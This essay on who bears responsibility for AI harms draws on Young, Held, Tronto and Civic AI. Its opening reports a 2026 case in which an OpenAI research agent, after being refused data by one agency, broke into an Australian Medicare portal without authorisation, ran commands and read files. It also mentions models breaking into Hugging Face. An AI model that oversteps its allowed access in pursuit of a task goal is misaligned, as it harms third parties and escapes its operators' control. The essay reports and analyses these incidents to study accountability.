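In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, largely from papers the government later gave to parliament.

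| Date in eastern Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check |
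| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the break-in |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |
| 23 November | The government releases almost 100 pages of emails and messages |

The direct damage was small. The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI also told the agency that OpenAI had found no sign of access to patients' records. Officials rated the impact as low, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling it "relatively minor".

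The delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the incident to tell Australia, and the portal stayed online with a weakness that anyone else who found it could have used. At the hearing, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thought it better to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to appear.

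OpenAI seems to have become faster at telling governments about hacks. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon said the company had told New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

Australia's government had duties here too. It had left an ageing system on the public internet and failed to notice an intruder. The warning then took nine days to get from an inbox to the prime minister's office. According to the released messages, the agency's head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI not to publicise the break-in without mutual agreement. This may have been for a good reason, such as giving staff time to check for other damage. But while Albanese criticised OpenAI for its delay, his own government waited two weeks after the email to tell the public. Australia has since set up a taskforce and is considering a law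 that would require companies to report such incidents.

### What the United States owed Australia

The break-in cannot be attributed to the United States. OpenAI is a private company, nothing in the public record suggests that an American official ordered the research task or controlled the agent, and the American government has not adopted the break-in as its own act.

Due diligence gives Australia a better argument, though not a strong one. *Due diligence in international law* (Besson, 2023) lists factors that make the standard stricter or looser, including the state's knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source, and how likely and severe the harm is. The United States had ample capacity to act and could have imposed rules on OpenAI that Australia could not. But there is no public evidence that the United States knew what OpenAI's agents were doing in June,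 and the harm was slight.

The rules for cyberspace are also weaker than the rules for cross-border smoke. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow wrongful cyber operations from their territory. States still dispute whether international law requires this. Under the experts' 2021 report, a state knows of an operation if it is aware of it or if someone has notified it in good faith. The state should then take reasonable steps to stop the operation, but it does not have to monitor everything on its networks.

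So the United States probably broke no rule of international law in June. Its position changed on 21 July, because OpenAI had announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which gave American officials good reason to ask whether other agents had attacked anyone abroad. OpenAI had found the Medicare incident by 12 August. If the government had required OpenAI to report what it found, American officials could have warned Australia about four weeks before OpenAI did. It is doubtful that the law required this for so small a harm. The duty is clearer on Goodin's argument, because Australians had no other way of finding out and a warning would have taken very little effort.

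The United States will find it harder to dismiss the next case. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of similar incidents. A government that knows this can no longer say it could not have foreseen another. If it still does not require companies to report such incidents, its ignorance is partly its own choice, and it will find it very hard to avoid Oyarzábal's question about what a state ought to have known.

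Australian officials appear to have complained to OpenAI rather than to Washington. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said Australia had expressed its "extreme concern" to Altman. It also describes existing tension with Washington over Australia's rules for technology companies. Going to OpenAI was understandable, since the company had the evidence and could fix the problem. But it also means nobody has tested what obligations the United States would have acknowledged.

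### States that buy AI and race to build it

Governments buy AI and want their own companies to win, so they are not neutral guardians of the public. In GCHRAGD's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), a group of UN human rights experts observes that many states buy and use AI systems without adequate safeguards for human rights. In Australia, a federal department used an OpenAI model to answer veterans' questions, according to iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs trials AI-enabled search*. The Australian government also wants American AI companies to invest in the country. A government with these interests may be lenient with a supplier.

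This does not remove the duty, any more than enjoying fast driving excuses a parent from strapping the children in. But it weakens the hope that a state will handle its responsibility well, and it gives people a reason to want courts, legislators and journalists who can check what their government does.

The American administration rejects the idea that it owes the public restraint. President Donald Trump explained why on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. He called AI, which his administration prefers to call "super intelligence" or SI, the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes him as saying that it is "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", which people must manage very carefully. He also said it was bringing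 prosperity to people around the world. He therefore opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that would control or stifle the technology. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

This is a claim about responsibility as well as growth. If AI brings as much prosperity as Trump expects, a government that delays it deprives its people of something valuable. If China took the lead, Americans might come to depend on systems influenced by a government they cannot vote out. Both considerations are serious, and they count most heavily against rules that would slow only the United States.

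They count for less against rules that bind both countries, since neither would then fall behind the other. A supporter of the administration could reply that nobody could check whether China was complying. That would be a reasonable objection to a shared limit on training, where cheating might decide the race, but a much weaker objection to a duty to warn other countries about break-ins. The United States would not lose its lead by telling Australia that a health portal had a security flaw, provided the warning did not reveal how the model worked.

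### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Even the administration has agreed to some cooperation. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced a dialogue, with its next meeting due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents.

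The two governments described the agreement in almost the same words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions, which differ mainly in the name. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council of an "AI Dialogue", although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House claimed both leaders had agreed to use the American term. Neither version specifies what counts as an incident, which matters more than the trivial disagreement over the name.

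That would be difficult to settle. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Medicare would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, because otherwise the governments might not know about an incident they should report to each other.

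American officials had modest expectations. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped the two sides would exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his advice to "harbor no illusions" about their differences. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, American restrictions on AI chips were causing new friction (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

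They did reach one understanding there. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent's account that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This goes further than a hotline because it limits what each state may do. But it is still only a verbal account of what two leaders said to each other, and neither side has explained how the other could check it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the same day that the governments had yet to settle the details of the incident channel.

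Most countries have no place in these talks, even though models from the United States or China can affect them. Soumya Awasthi, a researcher at an Indian think tank, argued in the Hindustan Times that responsibility will come to depend on which group of countries a system belongs to, and that incidents that cross between groups will "belong to no one". She wants India to press for a wider reporting arrangement that would also warn other countries.

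Australia's case shows why an alliance may not be enough. On 15 November it joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. The September agreement covers warnings between the United States and China, and would not have required either country to tell Australia about the Medicare portal.

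## The view that citizens and users share the responsibility

Governments rarely take on duties like that unless somebody presses them to. Australians could press Canberra to ask for a warning system, and Americans could press Washington to agree to one. People who think citizens and users share responsibility for AI believe both groups ought to apply this kind of pressure, even though they did not build the models and it would be unfair to blame them for the break-ins.

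### Young's social connection model

The best-known version of this view was originally about clothing. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that shoppers share responsibility for sweatshops, where employees typically work 10 to 16 hours a day in busy seasons and some are girls of 13 or 14. A long supply chain separates these workers from shoppers. The American retailer J.C. Penney alone had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A factory owner may say that he cannot afford better ventilation because of pressure from exporters, and the exporters can say much the same about retailers.

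Young called this a *structural injustice*. Many people and organisations pursue their own aims under rules that most of them accept, and together they leave whole categories of people under threat of domination or deprivation while others gain. She thought the ordinary way of assigning responsibility, the *liability model*, could not deal with this by itself. Under that model, someone who caused a harm knowingly and voluntarily is blamed or made to pay compensation. This works for a manager who has workers beaten, but it hardly applies to a woman who buys a shirt. Under Young's *social connection model*, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to help change it.

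Under the liability model, finding one party guilty usually clears the others, but on Young's model the retailer and the shopper are still responsible after the manager goes to prison. The liability model also treats a harm as a departure from normal life, whereas Young asks whether normal life is acceptable, including the fashion seasons and the money that brands spend on advertising. She cares more about what happens next than about who is to blame for the past. Because nobody can isolate one person's share in the result, she thinks people can meet this responsibility only by acting together. A shopper who gives up sweatshop clothes will not improve conditions by herself. Young intends her model to supplement liability, so she still wants the law to punish the manager.

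AI depends on similar work. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the conditions of *annotators*, who prepare the data that models learn from, closely resemble those in the sweatshops Young describes. She relies on *Feeding the Machine* (2024), a study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant. Many annotators in East Africa and South-East Asia work extremely long hours on very short contracts, for pay at or below subsistence level. Few users know about them, and companies can easily move the work elsewhere. Users also contribute their habits as well as their money. Mühlhoff (2025), in *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto*, points out that the shared habits of people who use digital services make most AI possible.

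The risk of a catastrophe is less obviously a structural injustice. On Young's definition, some people gain power or resources while others suffer, but a disaster that killed everyone would benefit nobody. A defender of her model could reply that the injustice comes earlier, when a few companies acquire the power to expose everyone else to the risk. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on showing what is wrong with that power. The liability model is also enough for cases with an identifiable culprit, such as whoever restarted the July tests, and these don't require a theory of social structures.

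Young disagreed with philosophers, including Hannah Arendt, who base this kind of responsibility on membership of a political community. She thought they had the order wrong, because people need common institutions only when their actions already affect one another. On her view, an Australian who pays an American developer has responsibilities that extend beyond Australia. How much connection is enough is less clear, and *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) aims to clarify what "connection" means. Paying for a subscription surely counts, but receiving a letter that a bank wrote with AI probably should not.

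### What the model asks of four people

Young expected critics to object that her model makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. She replied that people can share a responsibility without all having to do the same thing about it. *I. Young's Social Connection Model* explains that people share responsibility because they take part in the process, and that four *parameters* help them decide what to do. These are their *power* to influence the process, their *privilege* (how much they gain from it), their *interest* in changing it, and their *collective ability* (how easily they can act through an existing organisation). The Carnegie Council's account of a talk by Young describes the parameters as a way to decide where to put one's energy, since nobody can work on every injustice.

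A man who pays for an AI subscription has almost no power over the developer, which would not notice if he cancelled. But he gains from the product, so it is reasonable to expect some effort from him. His collective ability depends largely on where he works. Young mentions that in 2003 Milwaukee's council voted unanimously to buy city staff's clothing only from manufacturers that met certain labour standards. A developer would notice losing a council or a hospital as a customer, so if the man works for one, he and his colleagues could ask it to buy AI only from developers that promise to report break-ins quickly.

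A woman saving for a pension may own a small part of several AI companies without having chosen any of them. She gains when their shares rise, which gives her a reason to want fast growth, but she also needs the world to be in good order when she retires. She may be more able to act collectively than she thinks, because the pension fund already exists and can vote its shares. She and other savers could ask the trustees how they use those votes. This would achieve little at Anthropic, where the founders control a majority of the votes on general matters, but it might achieve more at a chip maker or an electricity company.

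An American voter has more power than most individuals, because her representatives can make laws that bind OpenAI and Anthropic. She can also join existing campaigns. Some politicians changed their position on data centres during the 2026 midterms, which suggests that public pressure can influence them. On Young's view, she should therefore do more than a voter elsewhere, and voting every two years is unlikely to be enough.

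The nurse in Melbourne has just as strong an interest in safe AI and far less power over the people who build it. But her own government buys AI models and is considering a law on reporting incidents. If she belongs to a union, it could press for the law and for stricter conditions on what hospitals buy. In *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, McKeown develops Young's view into a responsibility to take part in global civil society. So the union might work with American campaigners, who, unlike the nurse, can vote in American elections.

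The parameters are more useful for choosing a task than for deciding how much effort is enough. The same person can also rank high on one and low on another. The pension saver has privilege without much power, and an annotator has a strong interest in change but neither power nor privilege. Young gives no rule for weighing the parameters against each other.

### Buying, voting and speaking with AI's future in mind

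Young wrote about an injustice that was already happening. Persson and Hedlund (2021) ask in *The future of AI in our hands* whether individuals must also consider how their choices will affect AI's long-term development. For example, they ask whether consumers should avoid applications that sell their data to questionable businesses, and whether citizens should learn about biased AI in policing and protest against it.

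They borrow five principles from the debate about who should deal with climate change, and do not decide which is best. The principles of effectiveness, desert and ability give most of the responsibility to companies, governments and people who work on AI. These groups can do the most, and they also create most of the risks and potential benefits. The principles of equality and need support giving more responsibility to ordinary people, especially those most vulnerable to AI's effects.

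Persson and Hedlund defend giving vulnerable people more responsibility for steering AI, which sounds perverse and goes against the usual view in climate ethics that they should carry less. They argue that steering AI differs from paying to cut emissions because responsibility for a decision entitles people to influence it. In their example, an organisation makes its board responsible for the finances but forbids it to make financial decisions, which would be both irrational and wrong. By the same reasoning, anyone who holds the public responsible for AI's direction must also give it a say.

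They argue that individuals share the responsibility, with some qualifications. Being able to do something does not normally mean that a person ought to do it. But if everyone agrees that somebody must steer AI in a good direction, anyone able to help should do so, as long as the burden on them is reasonable. People can also become more able to help, so someone who knows too little about AI to choose well may have a duty to learn more, and governments and other institutions should help them.

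The agreement that Persson and Hedlund assume is limited, however. Almost everyone wants AI to be beneficial, but some people think this requires slowing it down and others speeding it up. Persson and Hedlund argue that people should take AI's future seriously, but their argument does not specify how to vote. An American who has studied the matter and votes for Trump because he opposes international regulation has arguably done what they ask.

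### Responsibility for the rules themselves

Buddeberg also wants citizens to examine the rules by which people judge AI. She combines Young's model with an idea from the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people share a *co-responsibility* before anyone assigns them a particular task. As members of a community that can communicate, they must find the problems they face, discuss them, and make sure someone has the job of solving them. They can set up institutions to help, such as the European Union's AI Office, but they should keep questioning the norms those institutions apply.

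California's and New York's reporting laws set such high thresholds for harm that OpenAI had no duty to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. Apel's co-responsibility requires people to ask whether those thresholds are right rather than accept the laws as they stand. Buddeberg holds that citizens share this duty both as users and as members of the political public. The duty also covers questions that no legislature has settled, such as whether doctors who rely on AI diagnoses will lose the ability to judge for themselves.

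Buddeberg sees it as a serious obstacle that the companies citizens are supposed to scrutinise increasingly control the platforms where citizens would discuss them, and that some politicians depend on the same platforms. She replies that the duty to oppose injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success, and that speaking up at least keeps the issue under discussion. This is a good answer to people who give up because the odds are poor. It is less convincing if the discussion cannot reach anyone who makes decisions, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. In that case the first task would be to create a forum that decision-makers have to listen to, as some experiments in public deliberation try to do.

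She also thinks that fear should guide the debate more than hope, following the philosopher Hans Jonas, and that the law should slow AI down so that people do not lose control of it. These views do not follow from Apel's theory alone, because it gives everyone affected a voice, and a patient waiting for a new drug might argue for speed.

### Whether the public can be blamed for failing to organise

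Young tried to avoid blaming ordinary people, but the philosopher Virginia Held was willing to. In a 1970 article, she argued that a random collection of strangers can be morally responsible for failing to act. In her best-known case, passengers in a subway car watch one man beat another to death, although together they could easily have stopped him. Held blames the passengers as a group because any reasonable person could see what to do.

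In another of Held's cases, passers-by could free a man from a collapsed building in several ways, but they never settle on one and he dies. Held blames them for not finding a way to decide, but not for failing to use any particular method, since it was not obvious which one they should use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) quotes her conclusion that such strangers should have become "an organized group capable of taking action".

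AI is more like Held's collapsed building than her subway car, because even people who agree about the danger disagree about the remedy. But the passers-by at the building could all see the trapped man and talk to one another. Stanley Bates, replying to Held in 1971, argued that such strangers are not really a random collection, because they face the same challenge and can communicate. The world's population is not discussing AI together in this way, and many people have either never heard of frontier developers or do not believe there is an emergency.

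The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a group is responsible only if others could fairly have expected it to act, given everything else that needs its attention. Many people are busy keeping a job or caring for a relative, so the public at large does not meet Held's conditions, at least for now.

Held's argument fits smaller groups much better. The AI company staff who called for slower development in July know about the danger, can contact one another and have proposed a remedy. They could try to form a union or another body able to decide on a joint stoppage. If they never try and a disaster follows, Held's argument would apply to them with some force. They would have a defence if organising would probably have got them fired and changed nothing.

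### Whether citizens answer for their state

Elections already give voters a way of deciding together. If a Californian company's model did serious damage in Australia and the United States agreed to pay for it, the money would come from American taxpayers, including those who had campaigned for stricter rules. Political philosophers disagree about whether this would be fair and, if so, why.

Anna Stilz, in *Collective Responsibility and the State* (2011), thinks the citizens of a democratic state that protects their basic rights should share such costs even if they opposed the policy. The state acts on their behalf, so repairing the damage is their task, but this does not mean they are to blame. Avia Pasternak's argument in *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021) rests instead on participation. She argues that people who intentionally play their part in maintaining a state can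 fairly be asked to share the costs without anyone measuring each person's fault. Her argument covers fewer people under an authoritarian government, where many take part only because they have no choice. That would make it harder to justify asking ordinary people in China to share the costs of a Chinese failure.

In *Not in Their Name* (2019), Holly Lawford-Smith argues that the state, understood as an agent that acts, consists of the government and those who work for it, and does not include ordinary citizens. On her view, voters are not members of the state in the way that employees are members of a company, so they are generally not culpable for what it does.

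Separating the duty to pay from blame removes some of this disagreement. An American who wanted a reporting law does not deserve blame for Congress's failure to pass one, but she may still have to help pay for the consequences, as she does for other public failures. Stilz and Pasternak think her relationship to the state explains why she should pay, whereas Lawford-Smith would have to find another reason, such as the benefits she gets from the state.

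*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model plays down how culpable the American people were, as a political collective, for continuing the Iraq war when they re-elected George W. Bush. The objection is strongest when one well-known policy decides an election. It would be hard to apply to AI, because voters who cared about data centres in 2026 were also weighing prices, immigration and much else. If a government wins an election mainly by promising to leave developers alone, its supporters will find it harder to deny any responsibility for the result.

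### Whether sharing responsibility lets the powerful escape

The main objection to these views is that people can easily avoid a responsibility that everyone shares. An executive can deflect blame by pointing to everyone else who is responsible. Sharing the responsibility this widely also gives an annotator a duty she lacks the means to fulfill.

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that responsibility is already shifting from companies to users. People work out how much energy it takes to thank a chatbot, which draws attention away from the companies that decide how large the models should be. OpenAI tells users to check important information, though one study found that AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. Companion apps remind teenagers that they are not talking to a real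 person instead of keeping them out. Maitra and colleagues also cite research on climate change to argue that public debate has limited room, so stories about personal choices often crowd out stories about policy.

Some evidence suggests that moral concern about AI changes what individuals do. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a study by de Mello and others in which people who scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition to AI used it 42% less. This fits the worry that moral concern ends in private abstention. The study does not show that these people campaigned or voted any less, as they would have if personal choices were crowding out politics.

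Maitra and colleagues do not claim that users have no responsibility, and they value restraint by people who choose it. They want remedies such as compensation, product recalls and new laws. Companies will seldom recall a profitable product unprompted, so somebody has to demand these remedies, and in a democracy that falls largely to citizens. Young would agree with most of this, since she too thought that one person's purchases change little and that people with more power have more responsibility. Both arguments are consistent with asking users to press for a law, but not with asking them to type fewer thank-yous.

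Young's view is more vulnerable to a criticism from Martha Nussbaum. Young died before finishing *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), which was published with a foreword by Nussbaum, according to the book's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. In the foreword, Nussbaum objected to Young's attempt to separate responsibility for the future from blame for the past. If people have a duty to act this year and do nothing, Nussbaum argued, then next year they are guilty of having failed. Otherwise they could ignore their duty indefinitely, because the next task would always lie ahead and no failure would count against them.

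Young had practical reasons for avoiding blame. She observed that people who feel accused become defensive and look for someone else to accuse, which is easy in a structural injustice because others really are involved. She also accepted that people who do too little may deserve criticism, though she did not want to call this blame. Avoiding blame may well be the right tactic with shoppers, but it is much less attractive with chief executives, who could change a great deal and may fail to do so for years. Nussbaum's point is persuasive if blame depends on what a person could reasonably have done. A developer that ignored its duty would then deserve a lot of blame, and a subscriber who never wrote to anyone would deserve very little.

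The burden on exposed people needs a different answer. Young thought that sweatshop workers share the responsibility to resist, because they have the strongest interest in change and know the most about their conditions. *Feeding the Machine* takes a similar view of AI's workers. But annotators have few other jobs to go to, and companies can replace them with people almost anywhere, so it would be cruel to tell them that they owe it to others to start a union.

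Young recognised part of this problem. She wrote that where employers or governments obstruct unions, workers can meet their responsibility only with support from others, who are often far away and better off. Persson and Hedlund likewise think that if vulnerable people are to have more responsibility, everyone else must help make them more able to carry it. Giving annotators a duty before they have influence would leave them worse off, since they would have a new obligation but no more power at work. The man with the subscription and the woman with the pension can act at far less risk, for instance by asking AI companies to use only suppliers that let their workers organise.

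## The view from care ethics

Like hospital cleaners, nursery staff and people who look after an elderly parent, annotators do work that others depend on but rarely have to think about. *Care ethics*, a family of moral theories that starts from dependence, puts this work of meeting needs at the centre of morality. When an AI system harms someone, care ethicists ask who was supposed to be looking after that person and who assigned that responsibility.

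### From moral psychology to politics

The psychologist Carol Gilligan started care ethics with *In a Different Voice* (1982). Her colleague Lawrence Kohlberg had ranked people's moral development by how well they reasoned from impartial principles, using a scale based on his studies of boys. In one of his test stories, a man cannot afford the drug that would save his wife. Jake, aged 11, said the man should steal it because a life is worth more than property. Amy, also 11, suggested a loan or a talk with the chemist, and worried that the wife might fall ill again while her husband was in prison. Amy scored lower than Jake on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan thought that Amy was answering a different question, about how people can avoid failing one another, and that the scale did not account for her answer.

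Nel Noddings, a philosopher of education, described care in *Caring* (1984) as a relationship between two people that is complete only when the person receiving care responds in some way. Virginia Held, who had blamed the subway passengers for standing by, applied care to society in *The Ethics of Care* (2006). She objected to political theories that picture citizens as independent adults making contracts, since nobody reaches adulthood without years of care from others.

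Joan Tronto, an American political theorist, asked who does the work of care and who gets out of it. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of her book *Moral Boundaries* (1993), she rejected the idea that care is a women's morality, partly because working-class people and people of colour also do more than their share of it. She argued that a society that looks down on care helps privileged people keep their power. In an interview, *Care ethics in theory and practice* (2024), she recalled telling students in 1982 about her "feminist nightmare", in which women won top jobs as lawyers and professors instead of becoming elementary school teachers, and somebody still had to teach the children.

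Tronto and Berenice Fisher defined care in 1990 as everything people do to "maintain, continue, and repair" their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. In Utne Reader's *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, Tronto admits that people are usually a little stunned by how much this covers. It includes the work of an engineer who patches a hospital's server as well as that of a nurse, but Fisher and Tronto did not generally count production or creative work as care. Keeping an existing model safe for the people who rely on it therefore counts as care, while training a more powerful one is mostly production.

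Fisher and Tronto divided care into four phases, and Tronto later added a fifth. Each demands a particular quality from the people involved.

| Phase | The work | The quality it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Noticing that someone has a need | Attentiveness |
| Caring for | Taking on the task of seeing that somebody meets it | Responsibility |
| Care-giving | Doing the work | Competence |
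| Care-receiving | Learning from the recipient whether the work met the need | Responsiveness |
| Caring with | Sharing out care over time so that people can rely on one another as equals | Solidarity |

Different people often handle different phases of care, so care can easily break down between phases. A manager may accept a task without ever doing it herself or hearing from the people it was meant to help.

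### Allocating responsibility

Tronto treats responsibility as something people settle among themselves, much as a family settles who will collect the children from school. People who argue over who is responsible for AI usually treat it as something to discover by establishing who had control, who knew what and who could have prevented the harm. In her lecture slides, Tronto (2014) defines democracy as the allocation of caring responsibilities, together with a method that gives every member of the community an equal voice in it. She imagines a responsibility-setting game in which everyone takes part. She borrows from the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker, who wanted ethics to "put people and responsibilities in the right places with respect to each other".

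On this view, people can allocate responsibilities badly even when they have the facts right. They can exclude someone from the discussion, which Tronto recognises as a way of giving that person the hardest tasks. They can also leave a task unassigned. If nobody has agreed to monitor how a model behaves after an update, an investigator may find nobody to blame, but everyone who took part in the allocation has a reason to reopen it.

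Allocation does not work for blame. If leaders carried on after a warning, a vote could not remove their fault, so people still have to find out who deserves blame. Allocation works better for forward-looking responsibility, because there is usually more than one fair way to divide future work. Young's social connection model also treats such duties as shared, but she left people to work out their own part. Tronto wants them to decide together who will do what, which makes it easier to notice when somebody has not done their part.

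### Passes, and "we only build the tool"

Powerful people can often avoid responsibility for care. Tronto calls this *privileged irresponsibility*: they benefit from other people's care without having to provide any or even notice it. In *Caring Democracy* (2013), Tronto describes the usual excuses as *passes*. People claim a protection pass because they defend others, a production pass because they earn money and make things, or a pass because they are busy taking care of their own. Those who claim the bootstrap pass say that everyone should manage by their own efforts, and those who claim the charity pass help only the people they choose.

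These can all be good reasons. For example, a surgeon who is operating should not also be cooking the patients' lunch. A reason becomes a pass when people use it to excuse themselves without consulting whoever will have to do the work instead, or without checking that anyone can do it.

"We only build the tool" is a version of the production pass. A hammer maker can fairly say it, because buyers can see what a hammer does and it will not change after they buy it. A hospital that pays for access to an AI model cannot inspect the training data, and the developer may later alter or withdraw the model. Keeping patients safe therefore requires some work that only the developer can do. The excuse is better for an open-weight model, since the hospital could keep a fixed copy and test it, though few hospitals have the staff for this. It is better still if the developer has warned hospitals not to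 use the model for medicine and its sales team is not also offering it to them.

Meta, Facebook's owner, is a similar case. In December 2025, Carrier Management (2025) published a Reuters investigation into internal documents that set out how Meta would stall regulators and put off verifying its advertisers unless new laws forced it to. Advertising brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue, yet the documents called this approach "reactive only", according to Communicate Online's *Meta Devised ‘Playbook’ to Delay Action Against Scam Ads, Reuters Report Reveals*. Other people ended up doing much of the work of spotting fraud. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that most of the tips sent through the Taiwanese government's app for reporting internet scams came from just 28 people, each of whom had reported more than 1,000 scams.

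### A model that hospitals come to rely on

Suppose a developer releases a model that can summarise patients' records. Hospitals start using it to brief night-shift nurses, including the nurse in Melbourne, and after two years the staff have stopped writing their own summaries.

Somebody first has to notice that patients now depend on the product. The developer could see this in its usage figures, which would jump at every change of shift. Managers could ask the nurses what they would do without the model and which patients' records it handles badly. If nobody pays attention, the first sign of this dependence may be an outage that leaves a ward unable to hand over its patients, and the developer may not have known that the ward was using its product.

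Named people then have to take on particular tasks. The developer could agree to warn hospitals before it changes or withdraws the model, and each hospital could appoint someone with the authority to switch it off. The health regulator would have to decide whether to inspect the model as a medical device. A good way to find gaps is to ask who would respond if the summaries started leaving out allergies in the middle of the night. If the developer and the hospital each name the other, that task still needs to be assigned.

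The work also has to be good. The developer should test each new version on records like the hospital's before nurses see it, and the nurses need time to compare some of the summaries with the original notes. Managers can easily count the time the model saves but forget the time spent checking it, and then nurses will either do the checking unpaid or stop doing it. A doctor could reread a sample of full records every week and count what the model missed. Staff could also work an occasional shift without the model to see whether they can still manage.

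Patients and nurses are the best judges of whether all this has met their needs, but patients cannot complain about a summary they have never heard of, so the hospital has to tell them about it. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, draw on work by the bioethicist Cornelius Ewuoso, who found that opaque AI creates three gaps in a clinic: doctors and patients do not know enough about how the system reached its result, nobody is clearly accountable for it, and patients cannot make an informed decision. Amugongo and his co-authors think explanations of a model's output are necessary but will not close these gaps. They also want a record of whom the developers consulted and how the developers used the answers. Complaints that never led to change would be a clear sign of failure, and complete silence from patients should worry the hospital too.

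Solidarity matters because some hospitals are far better able than others to find and handle faults. A large teaching hospital might work around a fault while a rural clinic keeps using the same version of the system. The hospitals should share what they find, and the developer should fix it for all of them. Governments may have to pay for a fallback system, since one hospital is unlikely to buy something that every other hospital could use for free. "Caring with" has failed if the same mistake turns up in a second hospital months after the first one reported it.

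Any competent safety manual would include much of this. But it could easily leave out the time nurses spend checking and the patients' need to know about the summaries, because its writers might never ask who does the extra work or what patients experience.

### Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care

Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, and Caroline Green, a researcher on social care, have tried to turn Tronto's phases into requirements for AI. They work at the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and call their approach *Civic AI*. The institute's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* lists six principles: Tronto's five qualities and *symbiosis*, which means that AI should remain a shared good that communities control, and that there is a point at which it has grown enough. Tang compares such a system to a *kami*, a Shinto spirit that watches over one place. A school, a clinic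 and a union might each have its own small system, which it could inspect and replace.

In the podcast *6-Pack of Care* (Tang and Green, 2025), the two also explain how the principles might work in practice. Tang suggests that randomly selected members of the public should help write the rules that developers publish for their models' behaviour. Green describes how people who receive care, people who provide it and technology companies met to define responsible AI for social care in the UK. The companies then wrote a pledge, which others are now signing. Tang hopes that such pledges will include deadlines, remedies and independent oversight, without which a company could sign one and change nothing.

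The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI* sometimes mistakenly describes AI itself as caring about people's needs and assuming "flexible responsibility". Tronto allocates responsibility among people, who can pay compensation or lose their jobs. Amugongo and colleagues warn that designing AI to be trustworthy can move trust from people to objects and obscure people's obligations. In a 2026 speech at Oxford, Tang put the principles better, as questions for whoever runs a system. Who is accountable, and what happens when they fail? Can those who are harmed force a repair? Can the system be shut down?

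Tang said that a system that fails any of the six tests is not ready to serve a democratic community. That would probably rule out most frontier models, which hundreds of millions of people use but hardly anyone can inspect. But a town that chose a small local system instead would still be at risk if a frontier developer ran a dangerous experiment. For this reason, the Institute seems right to present Civic AI as an addition to other work on AI safety.

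Tronto asked at the same event whether Civic AI could resist "wealth-care", by which she means looking after wealth instead of people. Tang replied with the results of an online exercise in which people taught AI agents their views and the agents deliberated on their behalf. The agents favoured treating computing power as a public utility. This is weak evidence of what the public wants, and it leaves open how anyone would take computing power from the companies that own it.

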